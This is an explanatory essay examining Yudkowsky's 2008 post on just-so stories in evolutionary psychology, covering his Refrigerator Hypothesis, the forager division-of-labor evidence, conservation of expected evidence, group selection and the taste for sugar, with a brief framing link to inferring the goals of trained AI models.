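# Yudkowsky's "Rational vs. Scientific Ev-Psych" and inferring the goals of optimized systems

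## What the post says and the background it assumes

Biologists often try to infer the goals of animals and humans from the natural selection that shaped their traits, and AI researchers do the same with the training of their models. The general question is how much we can learn about a system's goals from what selection or training favored. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, took up a small part of this question in "Rational vs. Scientific Ev-Psych", a short essay published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 January 2008. He asked how far a person may believe an evolutionary explanation that nobody has tested.

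### Selection and training

An optimization process repeatedly keeps whatever scores better on some measure. Natural selection is the classic case. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more copies of their genes become more common over the generations. The measure here is the number of gene copies, and selection works without anyone counting them.

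Training a neural network by reward is a newer case. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the network produces an answer or an action, and a grader (another program or model) gives it a score, called the reward. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. After many rounds, the network behaves in ways that tended to earn reward.

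A selection pressure is the tendency of a process to keep or strengthen traits that have a given effect. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors leave more copies of their genes, while a by-product is a trait that exists because it accompanied another trait that selection favored. Blood's ability to carry oxygen is an adaptation, and its redness is a by-product of the protein that carries the oxygen. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through relatives as well as through its own offspring, so a trait can spread by keeping nieces and nephews alive.

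Evolutionary psychology applies these ideas to the mind. The philosopher David Buller explains in *Evolution of the Mind*, a Scientific American critique of the field's popular branch, that evolutionary psychologists look for adaptations among the mental mechanisms that control behavior, not among the behaviors themselves. According to the best-known version of the view, the brain has many specialized mechanisms that evolved to solve the everyday problems of hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene, about 1.8 million to 10,000 years ago, and everyone has the same mechanisms except where males and females faced different problems. Yudkowsky's essay depends on that exception and on the difference between a mechanism and a behavior. Our ancestors had no refrigerators, so staring into one cannot be an adaptation, but a mechanism that evolved for some other purpose could still produce that behavior.

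### The phrase "just-so story"

Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, published in 1902, are children's tales about how the camel got his hump and the leopard his spots. The title later became an insult for any account of origins that lacks evidence. The insult predates the Harvard paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom some writers credit with it, according to NCSE's *Just-So Stories*, a history of the phrase by Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education. In 1918 the science writer Lancelot Hogben compared Lamarck's theory that animals pass on characteristics they acquire in life to Kipling's tale of the elephant whose nose a crocodile stretched into a trunk. In 1935 the anthropologist Earnest Hooton complained that anatomists had made the tarsier, a small primate that sits upright and has forward-facing eyes, the hero of a just-so story about human ancestry.

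Gould first used the phrase in 1977 and made it famous a year later in a *New Scientist* article on sociobiology, the forerunner of evolutionary psychology. One of his examples was David Barash's work on mountain bluebirds. The males attack rivals near the nest more fiercely before the eggs are laid than after. Barash reasoned that fighting has drawbacks and benefits the male only while his paternity is still in doubt. Gould granted that this explanation was plausible and might well be true. He objected that Barash had asserted it without a test, only because it was consistent with natural selection, and had then extended it to human adultery.

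Gould and the biologist Richard Lewontin made the general case in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They accused their colleagues of putting too much faith in "natural selection as an optimizing agent", and so breaking an organism into separate traits and telling an adaptive story about each. A spandrel is the tapering space left when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The arches would leave these spaces with or without decoration, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the builder made the spaces to hold them.

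Gould and Lewontin criticized adaptive storytellers for not testing their explanations and for ignoring explanations other than adaptation. Yudkowsky disputes the demand for tests. He says much less about the neglected alternatives, and his own example is weakest on that point.

### The ketchup and the refrigerator

When he still lived with his parents, Yudkowsky once stood at an open refrigerator, unable to find the ketchup. His mother reached behind a couple of bottles and took it out. She asked him why he didn't move things around instead of staring. His explanation was that men are hunters, who freeze when they can't find their prey and wait for it to wander into view, while women are gatherers, who move things and look behind them. He called this the Refrigerator Hypothesis and admitted that it was a just-so story, but said he would still bet on it.

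The hypothesis packs several claims together:

- Among hunter-gatherers everywhere, men hunted and women gathered.
- This left differences in ability, so that men throw spears better and women better remember where things are.
- Hunters who do not see prey where they expect it stand still until it appears.
- The same mechanism is at work in a man at an open refrigerator.

Yudkowsky thought the division of labor and the differences in ability were more or less settled, and that the controversial part was using them to explain behavior at the refrigerator.

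He then described how someone might test that step. Researchers would first check whether men and women in China and South Africa behave at the refrigerator as Americans do, and whether hunters actually freeze. Next, they would track the eye movements of a hunter waiting for prey, look for a characteristic pattern, and use simulations or game theory to show that the pattern is efficient. Finally, they would track the eyes of a man looking for ketchup. If his eyes followed the same pattern, the match would be too detailed to dismiss as a loose analogy. His plan leaves out one necessary step, which is to track women at the refrigerator too. If their eyes move the same way, the match would be evidence about how people look for things, not about hunting.

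Yudkowsky did not run these tests. He brought them up because some people who scoff at the bare hypothesis will take it seriously if they hear about the eye-tracker first. He thought this was a mistake, since a plan for an experiment is not an observation. He attributed the mistake to confusing rational evidence with scientific evidence. Rational evidence is anything that should change a reasonable person's credence, the probability they give to a claim. Scientific evidence is the part of rational evidence that others can check by repeatable experiment. If Yudkowsky tells a reader that his socks are white, the reader has good reason to believe him, but others can't check this by experiment.

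Yudkowsky concluded that a just-so story may deserve substantial credence even if nobody can think of a rigorous way to test it. The right credence is how strongly one would expect the story to pass such a test if someone devised one. This defends only some just-so stories, and a sequel on religion the next day explained why many others deserve little belief. The essay did not mention AI. The comparison with trained models comes from Yudkowsky's later writing and from other people.

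### How the factual claims have fared

Yudkowsky wrote that "Men hunt, women gather" was a human universal, "like it or not". One of the first commenters was unsure that the division was so sharp. Fifteen years later, Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim in *The Myth of Man the Hunter*, a survey of ethnographic reports. They picked 391 foraging societies from D-PLACE, a database of human cultures, and found explicit information about hunting for 63. Women hunted in 50 of the 63 (79 percent). In 36 of the 41 societies where the reports made women's intentions clear, women set out to hunt and did not merely kill animals they came across. Women took large animals in 17 of the 45 societies where the size of the game was known.

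An earlier estimate, by Gurven and Hill in 2009, had women hunting in 13 of 179 forager societies, or 7.3 percent, as Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman note. This is so far from 79 percent that the two estimates probably counted different things. Venkataraman, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Female foragers sometimes hunt, yet gendered divisions of labor are real*, checked the sources behind the 79 percent and found that a single report of a woman hunting was enough to classify a society as a "yes". The Hadza of Tanzania were a "yes", although hunting supplied 1.2 percent of what Hadza women brought in. The !Kung of southern Africa were also a "yes", although their ethnographer had written that women never take part in a hunt. The Jahai of Malaysia were classified as a "no" based on a sentence almost identical to the one about the !Kung.

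When Venkataraman and colleagues recoded the same sources by frequency, they found that in 16 of the 50 "yes" societies women hunted rarely or never, or the sources held no evidence that they hunted. They also found 2 societies where the original survey had missed women's hunting. Women hunted sometimes or frequently in 35 of the 63 societies (56 percent), and hunted big game that often in 9 (14 percent), two of which are the same population under different names. These figures do not describe foragers in general, because the sample is skewed toward societies where women hunt. Of the 63 societies, 22 were not in the database, and the survey counted 18 of those 22 as having women hunters. The survey also left out at least 18 societies for which the database had detailed accounts of hunting, none of which described women hunting.

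Anderson and her coauthors replied to such concerns in *Correction* (Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues, 2024), a notice attached to their article. They supplied page numbers for their sources and defended their broad use of "forager" by pointing out that the five groups which also farm or garden have the same share of women hunters as the rest. They also said a society entered the sample only if a source gave the sex of the people doing the killing. That rule may bias the result, because an ethnographer who assumed that hunters were men could have written simply "the hunters", and the society would have been excluded. The notice keeps the yes-or-no count, so the objection about frequency still applies.

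The claim is therefore true as a tendency, but not without exception. Venkataraman and colleagues report a gendered division of labor in every known contemporary forager society, with men doing most of the hunting. Men also gather. According to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, Hadza men pick plant food for themselves while hunting big game. An evolutionary explanation can rest on a tendency, provided it was strong and lasted long enough, but evidence about the distant past is thin. *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* examines the wear on stone points from the graves of a woman and a man who lived in the high Andes about 9,000 years ago, and concludes that both probably hunted large mammals. This evidence covers only two people, and 9,000 years ago is recent in human evolution. Buller argues in Scientific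 American that fossils reveal little about how early humans lived together, and that living foragers differ too much to stand in for them.

Research on memory for where things are has had better results. In the standard test, people study an array of objects, then see a second array in which some objects have traded places, and women identify more of the moved objects than men do. This is the only spatial task with a documented female advantage, according to *The Processing of Object Identity Information by Women and Men*, whereas men do better at navigation and at mentally rotating shapes. The psychologists Silverman and Eals traced the women's advantage to selection for gathering food within a small home range. *Sex based differences in functional connectivity during a working memory task* reports that a later review by Voyer and colleagues found significant sex differences, mostly favoring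 women. But Silverman and Eals also found that women were better at remembering which objects they had seen, regardless of location, and a history of gathering explains this general memory for objects less readily than it explains memory for places.

The largest body of data bears on this only indirectly. In *Sex Differences in Episodic Memory Variance*, Asperholm, van Leuven and Herlitz (2020) analyzed 535 studies covering 962,946 people to compare how much men's and women's scores varied, not their average scores. Men's scores varied more on tasks about locations, and women's varied more on tasks about routes. The differences were mostly small, and easy tests may have produced some of them, since scores can't spread much higher when a group is already close to the maximum. That explanation would fit women scoring closer to the maximum on location tasks and men on route tasks.

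The memory results don't extend to the ketchup example, because remembering where a bottle stood is different from habitually moving another bottle to look behind it. At best, they make it more believable that gathering shaped the mind in some way.

The claim about freezing has the least support. One commenter objected that hunters move a good deal, often to flush the animal out, and another replied that a hunter who suspects prey is nearby will keep still, because animals are excellent at spotting motion. Ethnographers have recorded both. In the net hunts of the Mbuti in Congo, women usually flush out the game, Anderson and colleagues write. In Franz Boas's nineteenth-century account of Inuit sealing, which Venkataraman and colleagues retell, women and children scare seals away from their breathing holes until one surfaces where a man waits with a spear. These accounts don't show whether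 hunters keep still by an inherited reflex, or whether men have that reflex more than women do.

### Other explanations for the staring

Commenters on the post, in 2008 and in later discussions, offered simpler explanations. The most serious is that women get more practice. In most societies women and girls put the groceries away and do the cooking, and anyone who does that for years learns how to find things in a crowded refrigerator. One commenter proposed watching professional cooks of both sexes, who have had similar practice, which would be far cheaper than putting an eye-tracker on a hunter. If male cooks still stared more than women who seldom cook, that would be evidence against the practice explanation. Another commenter replied that female cooks may have started practicing earlier, at home, so the two groups of cooks would not be perfectly matched.

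The same commenters disagreed about what finding the pattern in every culture would show. One side took universality as a sign of inheritance, since arbitrary customs ought to vary more. The other pointed out that people everywhere know that women bear children, and they arrange work around that fact, which could produce similar roles and habits without any inherited difference in psychology. This weakens the first of Yudkowsky's proposed tests, because finding that Chinese and South African men also stare into refrigerators would fit both explanations if their wives and mothers do the cooking.

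Age is another possible explanation. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky's mother was older than he was and had had more time to learn not to search the same shelf from the same angle. Another recalled the same scene from his teenage years, except that his father moved the bottles. One father does not refute a claim about averages, but his example shows how little the original scene could establish. The mother and son differed in sex, age and household experience, and any of the three would account for who found the ketchup.

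## Does a planned test make a hypothesis more credible?

Yudkowsky objected to people who dismiss the Refrigerator Hypothesis until they hear about the eye-tracker. His objection relies on posts from the previous August, where he argued that plenty of good evidence isn't scientific evidence and that nobody can gain confidence from a result they expect but haven't seen.

### Evidence that isn't scientific

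The white socks come from an earlier post, *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), in which Yudkowsky wrote that he was wearing them at 8:33 p.m. on 18 August 2007. *Rational Evidence*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace, says a statement like this is rational evidence if its likelihood depends on whether the hypothesis is true. People rarely lie about their socks, so he would have been much less likely to write this if his socks had been black. He could also have testified to it in court.

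In his essay on evolutionary psychology, Yudkowsky called the claim about the socks unscientific, and a commenter replied that anyone could measure the light they reflected. Only someone in the room that evening could have done so. Yudkowsky's deeper reason was that science consists of generalizations, which people can test again on new cases. A theory about supernovae is scientific in this sense, whereas the fact that a certain telescope recorded a certain supernova is history. The existence of Alexander the Great is also history, and a reasonable person believes in it on the word of Plutarch and other ancient authors.

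Yudkowsky's socks example doesn't show that an untested evolutionary story has similarly strong evidence, because he could see his socks directly, while the evolution of a freezing reflex in hunters was never observed.

### The argument and the rule behind it

Yudkowsky's argument about the eye-tracker has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Refrigerator Hypothesis makes the same claim whether or not anyone has a plan to test it.
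2. A plan is not a result. Until someone runs the experiment, there is no new observation in the hypothesis's favor.
3. Expecting the experiment to succeed is no reason to raise one's credence in advance, because the expectation already depends on that credence.
4. Therefore a test plan makes the hypothesis more scientific without making it more probable.

Yudkowsky suspected that a planned test misleads people through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how good it feels. They approve of science, and the plan makes the hypothesis sound scientific, so they judge it more probable.

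The third premise follows from a rule that Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If H is the hypothesis and E is a possible result of the test, then:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

Here P(H) is today's credence in H, P(E) is the chance of getting the result, and P(H|E) is the credence one should have after getting it. H can be true with E or without E, so P(H) is the sum of those two probabilities. Each equals the chance of the outcome multiplied by the credence in H given that outcome. Today's credence is therefore an average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Anyone who expects a test to raise their credence on average should have raised it already.

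Yudkowsky took an example of people breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard condemned witches' confessions and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. Judges treated a bad life as proof that an accused woman was guilty, but they treated a good life as proof too, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous. By the rule, if one of these facts counts against her, the other must count in her favor. An explanation that fits opposite observations equally well gets no support from either. A commenter on the 2008 essay made the same complaint about evolutionary psychology, which could explain why women act provocatively when fertile (they conceive) and also why they don't (they avoid the risk of rape).

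### A worked example

Suppose someone gives an evolutionary story a credence of 0.2 and plans a test. The story has a 0.9 chance of passing if it is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. Now picture 1,000 stories like this one. Of the 200 true stories, 180 pass, and of the 800 false stories, 240 pass. That makes 420 passes, so the chance of a pass is 0.42. Since 180 of the 420 are true, a pass raises credence to about 0.43. Only 20 of the 580 stories that fail are true, so a failure lowers credence to about 0.03. The weighted average is the credence we started with:

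0.42 × 0.43 + 0.58 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2

A person who has announced this test but not run it should stay at 0.2.

These numbers also show that the last sentence of Yudkowsky's essay needs correcting. He wrote that we should believe a story as strongly as we expect a rigorous experiment to succeed. In the example, the expectation is 0.42 but the credence is 0.2, because so many false stories pass. The two are certain to match only if the test never errs, though they can also match by chance if false passes and false failures balance. Perhaps Yudkowsky meant "rigorous" to exclude tests that err, but some of the tests he proposed would err a lot. For example, someone could be fairly sure that men in China also stare into refrigerators, while doubting that hunting has anything to do with it.

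### What a plan reveals about its author

Several commenters replied that a test plan is itself an observation. A stranger with an evolutionary story could be a crank, but one who has also worked out how to test it has shown some grasp of scientific method, risked being proved wrong in public, and examined the idea closely without finding a fatal defect. One commenter compared this to learning that someone has bet money on their own view.

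They were right, and their point is consistent with the rule. Suppose 60 percent of true ideas and 40 percent of false ideas come with a plan to test them. Hearing a plan then raises a credence of 0.2 to about 0.27, and learning that there is no plan lowers it to about 0.14. Since 44 percent of all ideas in this example come with a plan, the average credence is still 0.2. The rule forbids listeners to raise their credence because of a result they hope to see, but here they have already heard the plan.

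Yudkowsky's second premise is therefore too strong, but the correction is small compared with the change he described, from dismissing the hypothesis out of hand to thinking it might be right. To move from 2 percent to even odds, a listener needs evidence that is 49 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The plan in the example is only 1.5 times as likely. Plans also take little effort to make, and if audiences reward them, people with false ideas will learn to supply them too. As one commenter conceded, a listener who already knows how careful the proposer is learns little from the plan.

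Another commenter doubted the first premise, that the hypothesis stays the same. Some listeners may not realize until they hear about the eye movements that Yudkowsky means a single mechanism, at work in both the hunter and the man at the refrigerator. Their credence can reasonably change at that point. The rule describes someone who already understands the hypothesis and has worked out what follows from it, and real people often haven't. But better understanding can lower credence as easily as raise it. One reader responded to the eye-tracker plan by betting that the experiment would disprove the hypothesis.

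### Too many stories for one anecdote

The commenters also complained that people can invent endless evolutionary explanations for the same fact, so one scene in a kitchen isn't enough to choose between them. Yudkowsky later made the general point in *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009). He imagined a murder without clues in a town of a million people. A detective suggests that the police consider Mortimer Snodgrass, only because he could have done it. Two colleagues propose their own enemies, one with black hair and one blonde. Then a witness reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police arrest Mortimer, the only brown-haired person on their list, forgetting everyone else in town with brown hair.

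He illustrated this with a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates. About 27 bits reduce them to roughly ten, and only 4 more give better than even odds of picking the right one. Most of the evidence is therefore needed before a particular answer deserves attention. Someone who starts by asking whether the hunting story is true has skipped gathering that evidence.

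This counts against Yudkowsky's willingness to bet on the Refrigerator Hypothesis, though not against his account of evidence. Practice and age explain the scene with his mother as well as hunting does, so the scene doesn't support hunting over them. His eye-tracker passage also comes close to the "glowing word-pictures of confirming observations that could happen but haven't happened yet" that he warned against in the 2009 post.

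Yudkowsky did have a reason to propose the hypothesis, just as a detective with an informant's tip has a reason to name Mortimer even if no court would admit the tip. His evidence was the division of labor among foragers and the research on women's memory for locations. These are reasons to take some story about hunting and gathering seriously, but they are much weaker reasons to believe the part about freezing.

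### Why a field may insist on tests anyway

Demanding tests can be good policy even when it excludes true beliefs. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky imagined a police commissioner who confides that a certain man is the city's crime boss. A listener would be wise to believe this and avoid insulting the man. Courts still don't convict people on a commissioner's word, and Yudkowsky thought they were right not to. If they did, the police might catch many real crime bosses at first, but the power would attract corruption, the real bosses would hide better, and a growing share of the convicts would be innocent.

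Science similarly has stricter standards in order to maintain a pool of especially reliable beliefs. If journals accepted evolutionary stories just for being plausible, researchers would get better at writing plausible stories. Gould thought this had already happened in 1970s biology, and complained that "virtuosity in invention" had replaced testability.

Yudkowsky can accept all of this, because an editor may give a story a credence of 0.2, or even 0.7, and still refuse to print it as an established result. But the policy also affects what outsiders should believe. Most people hear evolutionary explanations secondhand, and an expert's endorsement is weaker evidence if experts in that field seldom test their ideas. A reader who scoffs at an untested story may therefore be reacting sensibly to the reputation of its source.

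### Can evidence refute evolutionary hypotheses?

Gould and Lewontin wrote in 1979 that they would object less to adaptive explanations if these could, even in principle, be rejected for lack of evidence. Critics of evolutionary psychology have since repeated the charge that its theories can't be refuted. In *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories* (2002), the psychologists Conway and Schaller argued that the theories are as easy to refute as others in psychology but harder to confirm, and that people are really bothered by the difficulty of confirming them.

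One example is the preferred age of a partner. An evolutionary theory predicts that men prefer younger women because they are more fertile, and that women prefer older men because they have more resources. A theory based on present-day social roles makes the same prediction, because men have more status and women depend on them for resources. Finding this pattern would therefore support both theories without favoring either, and failing to find it would count equally against both.

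Conway and Schaller described three inferences that a scientist has to accept:

- from the data to a hypothesis, such as that men prefer younger partners
- from the hypothesis to a theory of how people's minds work today
- from that theory to an account of how such minds evolved

At each step, Conway and Schaller multiplied how well the evidence or logic fits by how far the scientist can rule out alternatives. In their made-up example, the fit is 0.7 and the chance that an alternative is responsible is 0.1, so each step scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Multiplying the scores across steps gives a confidence of 0.63 in the hypothesis, 0.40 in the psychological theory and 0.25 in the evolutionary account. They expected the last step to be harder than the others, because many other causes could have acted over tens of thousands of years. Similarly, an eye-tracker match between the hunter and the man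 at the refrigerator would support the claim that one mechanism is at work in both, but not that selection for hunting produced it.

They advised theorists to count the costs of a supposed adaptation as well as its benefits, to spell out the mechanism, and to look for predictions that rival theories don't make. In the worked example, a prediction of the last kind might give a false story only a 0.05 chance of passing instead of 0.3. A pass would then raise credence from 0.2 to 0.82 instead of 0.43.

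The most direct reply to the charge that evolutionary psychology's theories are unfalsifiable is a list of its hypotheses that failed. Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues describe three in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (2026). The researchers are defending their own field, and one of them, David Buss, wrote a standard textbook on it. They cite a survey in which 111 academics rated the claim that the field's theories are unfalsifiable. The average was 2.89 on a 5-point scale, which suggests divided opinion more than a consensus against the field.

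The best-known of the three is the ovulatory shift hypothesis, which holds that women generally seek a reliable partner but, when fertile, seek "good genes" from other men. Their taste for masculine or symmetrical men should therefore increase around ovulation. Early studies found this, and a meta-analysis of 134 effects found small shifts when women judged men as short-term partners. Larger and more careful studies mostly did not find the predicted shifts. One followed 584 women, measured their hormones, and found no link between ovulation and a preference for masculine faces. Another used urine tests to time ovulation in 157 women. When fertile, the women found men in general more attractive, but not masculine men in particular. Some of the scientists who first proposed the hypothesis now say their early claims were too bold, though they doubt that every shift is zero.

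According to the mate deprivation hypothesis, men evolved to be more likely to commit rape when they have no other chance to reproduce. In a survey of 156 young heterosexual men, expected income was unrelated to sexual coercion, and men with more consensual partners were more likely to report having used force. Two later studies found a similar pattern. Costello and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is almost certainly false. The results contradict its predictions about which men are more likely to be sexually coercive. They are weaker evidence about how deprivation would affect any one man, because men who pursue sex more aggressively may have both more partners and more victims.

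The kin altruism hypothesis is that genes for male homosexuality persisted because gay men helped their relatives raise children. Studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, the United States and Britain found that gay men invest no more in their relatives' children than straight men do, and one found that they gave their siblings less money. The fa'afafine of Samoa, who are biologically male and attracted to men, are somewhat more generous uncles than other men. But a niece or nephew shares half as many of a man's genes as his own child would, so his help would have to add two nieces or nephews for every child he didn't have, and no group studied comes close to that.

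These cases refute the blanket charge that evolutionary hypotheses can't fail. But they are little evidence of how many can, since Costello and colleagues picked some of the clearest failures they could find and admit that the field also contains vague speculation that predicts nothing specific. Costello and colleagues also allow researchers to revise a failed hypothesis while keeping the broader theory behind it. For example, Buss and a colleague predicted in 1990 that calling a rival promiscuous would always make the rival less attractive. When this proved wrong, researchers limited the claim to women competing for long-term partners. A revision like this is legitimate if it leads to new predictions that could also fail, but otherwise it begins to resemble the reasoning of Spee's judges.

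Costello and colleagues accept that no single experiment can show that a mechanism evolved by selection, and they ask for converging evidence from other cultures, other species and child development. They also point to predictions precise enough to be risky. Lewis and colleagues reasoned in 2015 that a certain curve in the lower back would have reduced the strain of pregnancy for ancestral women, and that men should have evolved to find that curve attractive. They took the best angle, 45.5 degrees, from the orthopedic literature before showing men altered pictures of women, and the men preferred angles close to it. If the preference were arbitrary, it would probably have centered on some other angle, so this result is better evidence than a finding that men like curved backs. It still doesn't establish that the preference evolved, because men who had learned to like a healthy posture might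 choose much the same angle.

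## What selection does and does not put into a mind

Before anyone tests an evolutionary explanation, its plausibility depends largely on whether natural selection could have produced the trait in the way the explanation requires. Yudkowsky discussed this in "A Failed Just-So Story", a short sequel published on 5 January 2008, the day after his essay on the refrigerator. He suggested that just-so stories may have a bad reputation because so many of them look absurd to serious students of the field.

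Yudkowsky's example was religion, which appears to exist in every culture and often demands substantial sacrifices. He had heard a few times that religion evolved because it bound tribes together and helped them defeat tribes without it, though he couldn't find a published example of this claim. Nobody had proposed a repeatable experiment to test the hypothesis, but he objected to it because he thought it was almost certainly wrong, and he expected it to fail a valid experiment.

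### Why a benefit to the tribe is not enough

The tribal explanation relies on group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outdo groups that don't, even though it puts the individuals who carry it at a disadvantage. A small example with two tribes of 100 people each shows that this is possible. Altruists make up 80 percent of the first tribe and 20 percent of the second. The more altruists a tribe has, the more children everyone in it has, up to twice as many in a tribe made up only of altruists. But within each tribe, altruists have 10 percent fewer children than their selfish neighbors.

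After one generation, the altruists' share has fallen in both tribes, to about 78 and 18 percent. But the first tribe has grown so much more than the second that altruists are now 53 percent of the whole population, up from 50. If each tribe had started out half altruist, neither would have outgrown the other, and the altruists' share would have fallen to 47 percent. Group selection therefore works only if groups differ and stay different. Migration and intermarriage make them more alike, and large groups differ less by chance than small ones.

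Yudkowsky had given the general condition two months earlier, in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007):

C/B < F_ST

C is the fitness the altruist loses by helping, B is the fitness the recipients gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an individual and the neighbors who benefit. F_ST depends on how the population divides into groups. If the altruist loses 3 units of fitness and the recipients gain 30, F_ST has to be above 0.1.

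His figures for religion came from a simulation he cited in the same essay. Altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3 percent, groups of pure altruists were twice as fit as purely selfish groups, and migrants from other groups replaced 20 percent of the dead. Altruists and selfish individuals coexisted in groups of 25, but selfishness took over completely in groups of 50 or when the fitness loss rose to 6 percent. When the loss was above 10 percent, altruism could survive only in groups of about five. That is too few people for a tribe, so a faith that lowers the believer's fitness and benefits only the tribe seems unlikely to evolve.

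These numbers come from one model with one migration rate, and Yudkowsky called its assumptions unrealistically generous to group selection without explaining why. He also pointed to the sex ratio at birth. A tribe could grow faster with many more daughters than sons, since a few men can father all the children. But where women outnumber men, the average son has more children than the average daughter, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Individual selection therefore pushes births back toward equal numbers of sons and daughters, which is roughly the human ratio.

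### Beetles, hens and soil

Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky's evidence includes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected groups of insects for low numbers. In Yudkowsky's account, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding.

Wade's own report, *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), is less dramatic. He kept colonies of flour beetles and founded new ones every 37 days, from the largest colonies in one treatment and from the smallest in another. A control treatment had no selection between colonies. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the colonies selected for large size averaged 178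 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. The controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50, a decline Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Selecting the largest colonies therefore mostly prevented this decline.

Wade traced the differences partly to cannibalism and partly to changes in fecundity, fertility, body weight and development time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked Yudkowsky's version in a footnote to *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). In Wade's chart, adults from colonies selected for small populations ate fewer eggs and larvae than the controls did, and about as many as adults from colonies selected for large populations. Carlsmith found nothing about female larvae. Goldsby and colleagues say that cannibalism was higher when small groups were propagated, and they cite a later paper by Wade (1980) in the same passage, so Yudkowsky may have had some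 basis for part of his account. But he was wrong to present cannibalism as the whole result. Changes in fecundity are closer to the restraint he ruled out, although a beetle that lays fewer eggs is not necessarily doing so for its neighbors' benefit.

The experiment also shows that selection between groups can work. A commenter in *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?* made this point, and another replied that Yudkowsky had never denied it. He was criticizing earlier biologists' habit of predicting whatever outcome they found beautiful.

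The biologist David Sloan Wilson, the best-known defender of group selection, thinks his colleagues have ignored strong laboratory evidence for it. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he describes William Muir's attempts to breed hens that lay more eggs. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens had succeeded by attacking their cagemates. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose 160 percent in six generations. The hens in each cage were sisters, which led some biologists to credit kin selection, the spread of a trait through help to relatives. Wilson answers that the hens were sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain the difference between the results.

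Wilson's soil experiment is a more direct challenge to figures like Yudkowsky's. He and William Swenson filled pots with sterilized soil and added six grams of thoroughly blended live soil to each, so every pot started with millions of microbes and almost the same mixture of species. The pots still diverged, and some grew a mat of algae. The experimenters repeatedly started new pots with soil from under the largest or the smallest plants, which produced soils that made plants grow larger or smaller. Simple models assume that a single gene makes an individual altruistic, and therefore that big groups hardly differ. In the pots, interactions among the microbes turned tiny differences into large ones.

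Yudkowsky's limits on tribe size are therefore not general laws. But Muir and Wilson chose which groups would reproduce and kept those groups separate, and no breeder does this for tribes. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists what favors group selection: little migration, small groups, close relatedness and the complete extinction of failed groups. Most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation in nature, though the dispute continues.

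### Explaining religion without group selection

Yudkowsky went too far in assuming that a story about tribal unity has to rely on group selection. Commenters on the sequel pointed out that if people in cohesive groups survive better than loners, selection among individuals can favor whatever helps a person join a group and stay in it. Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, makes the same distinction. A warrior who drives off attackers saves himself and his family as well as his village. Group selection adds to the explanation only when helping the group harms the helper. If humans had evolved to make such sacrifices, Pinker argues, they would make them spontaneously and without reward, just as they seek sweet food or love their children. Otherwise, they should have to be conscripted, paid or manipulated into making them.

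Yudkowsky's own suggestion was that believers left more descendants because communities killed heretics. This requires no group selection, but a community can punish unbelievers only once most people believe. The threat could therefore keep faith common, but it doesn't explain how faith became common. Commenters also noted that such killings would favor people who merely pretended to believe, and one doubted that killing heretics was typical before religions that demand exclusive belief. Yudkowsky's evidence was Socrates and the burnings of a few centuries ago, which are recent compared with the time an emotion takes to evolve.

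Religion may instead be a by-product of people's skill at imagining what others think, which may lead them to imagine minds without bodies. Yudkowsky gave this possibility only two sentences, but it has more support among researchers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Approaches to Religion*, many in the field hold this view, and some call it the "Standard Model".

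By-products don't explain why some religions spread so widely or demand so much. Atran and Henrich propose that competition among groups gradually combined these by-products into packages of belief and ritual that secured commitment and large-scale cooperation. Norenzayan has a similar theory, in which the by-products came first and rapid cultural change followed. Here competition between groups selects customs rather than genes. One commenter explained that the difference matters because victors in tribal wars often killed the men and kept the women, so the losers' genes survived while their culture disappeared. Converts can also adopt a religion within a generation, without any genetic change. Pinker accepts that some cultures outcompete others, but he considers "selection" a loose metaphor for this, because leaders design institutions deliberately and successful groups usually grow instead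 of producing copies of themselves.

The claim that religion helped tribes win wars is therefore much more believable as an account of culture than of inherited psychology. We need to know which of the two it is about before we can estimate its probability.

### Why people like sugar

Even when selection clearly favored a trait, it doesn't follow that the animal wants what selection favored. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), whose title comes from a phrase by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited rather than working out what would spread their genes and then doing it.

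The standard example is the taste for sugar. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and those who liked sweet, ripe food tended to eat better and leave more children. Selection therefore left people with a liking for sweetness, not a desire for calories, let alone for copies of their genes. As long as sweetness reliably indicated useful food, all three motives would have led to much the same meals, but in a rich country today they lead to different ones. People eat ice cream even when extra calories harm them, and they still enjoy it after learning why the taste evolved.

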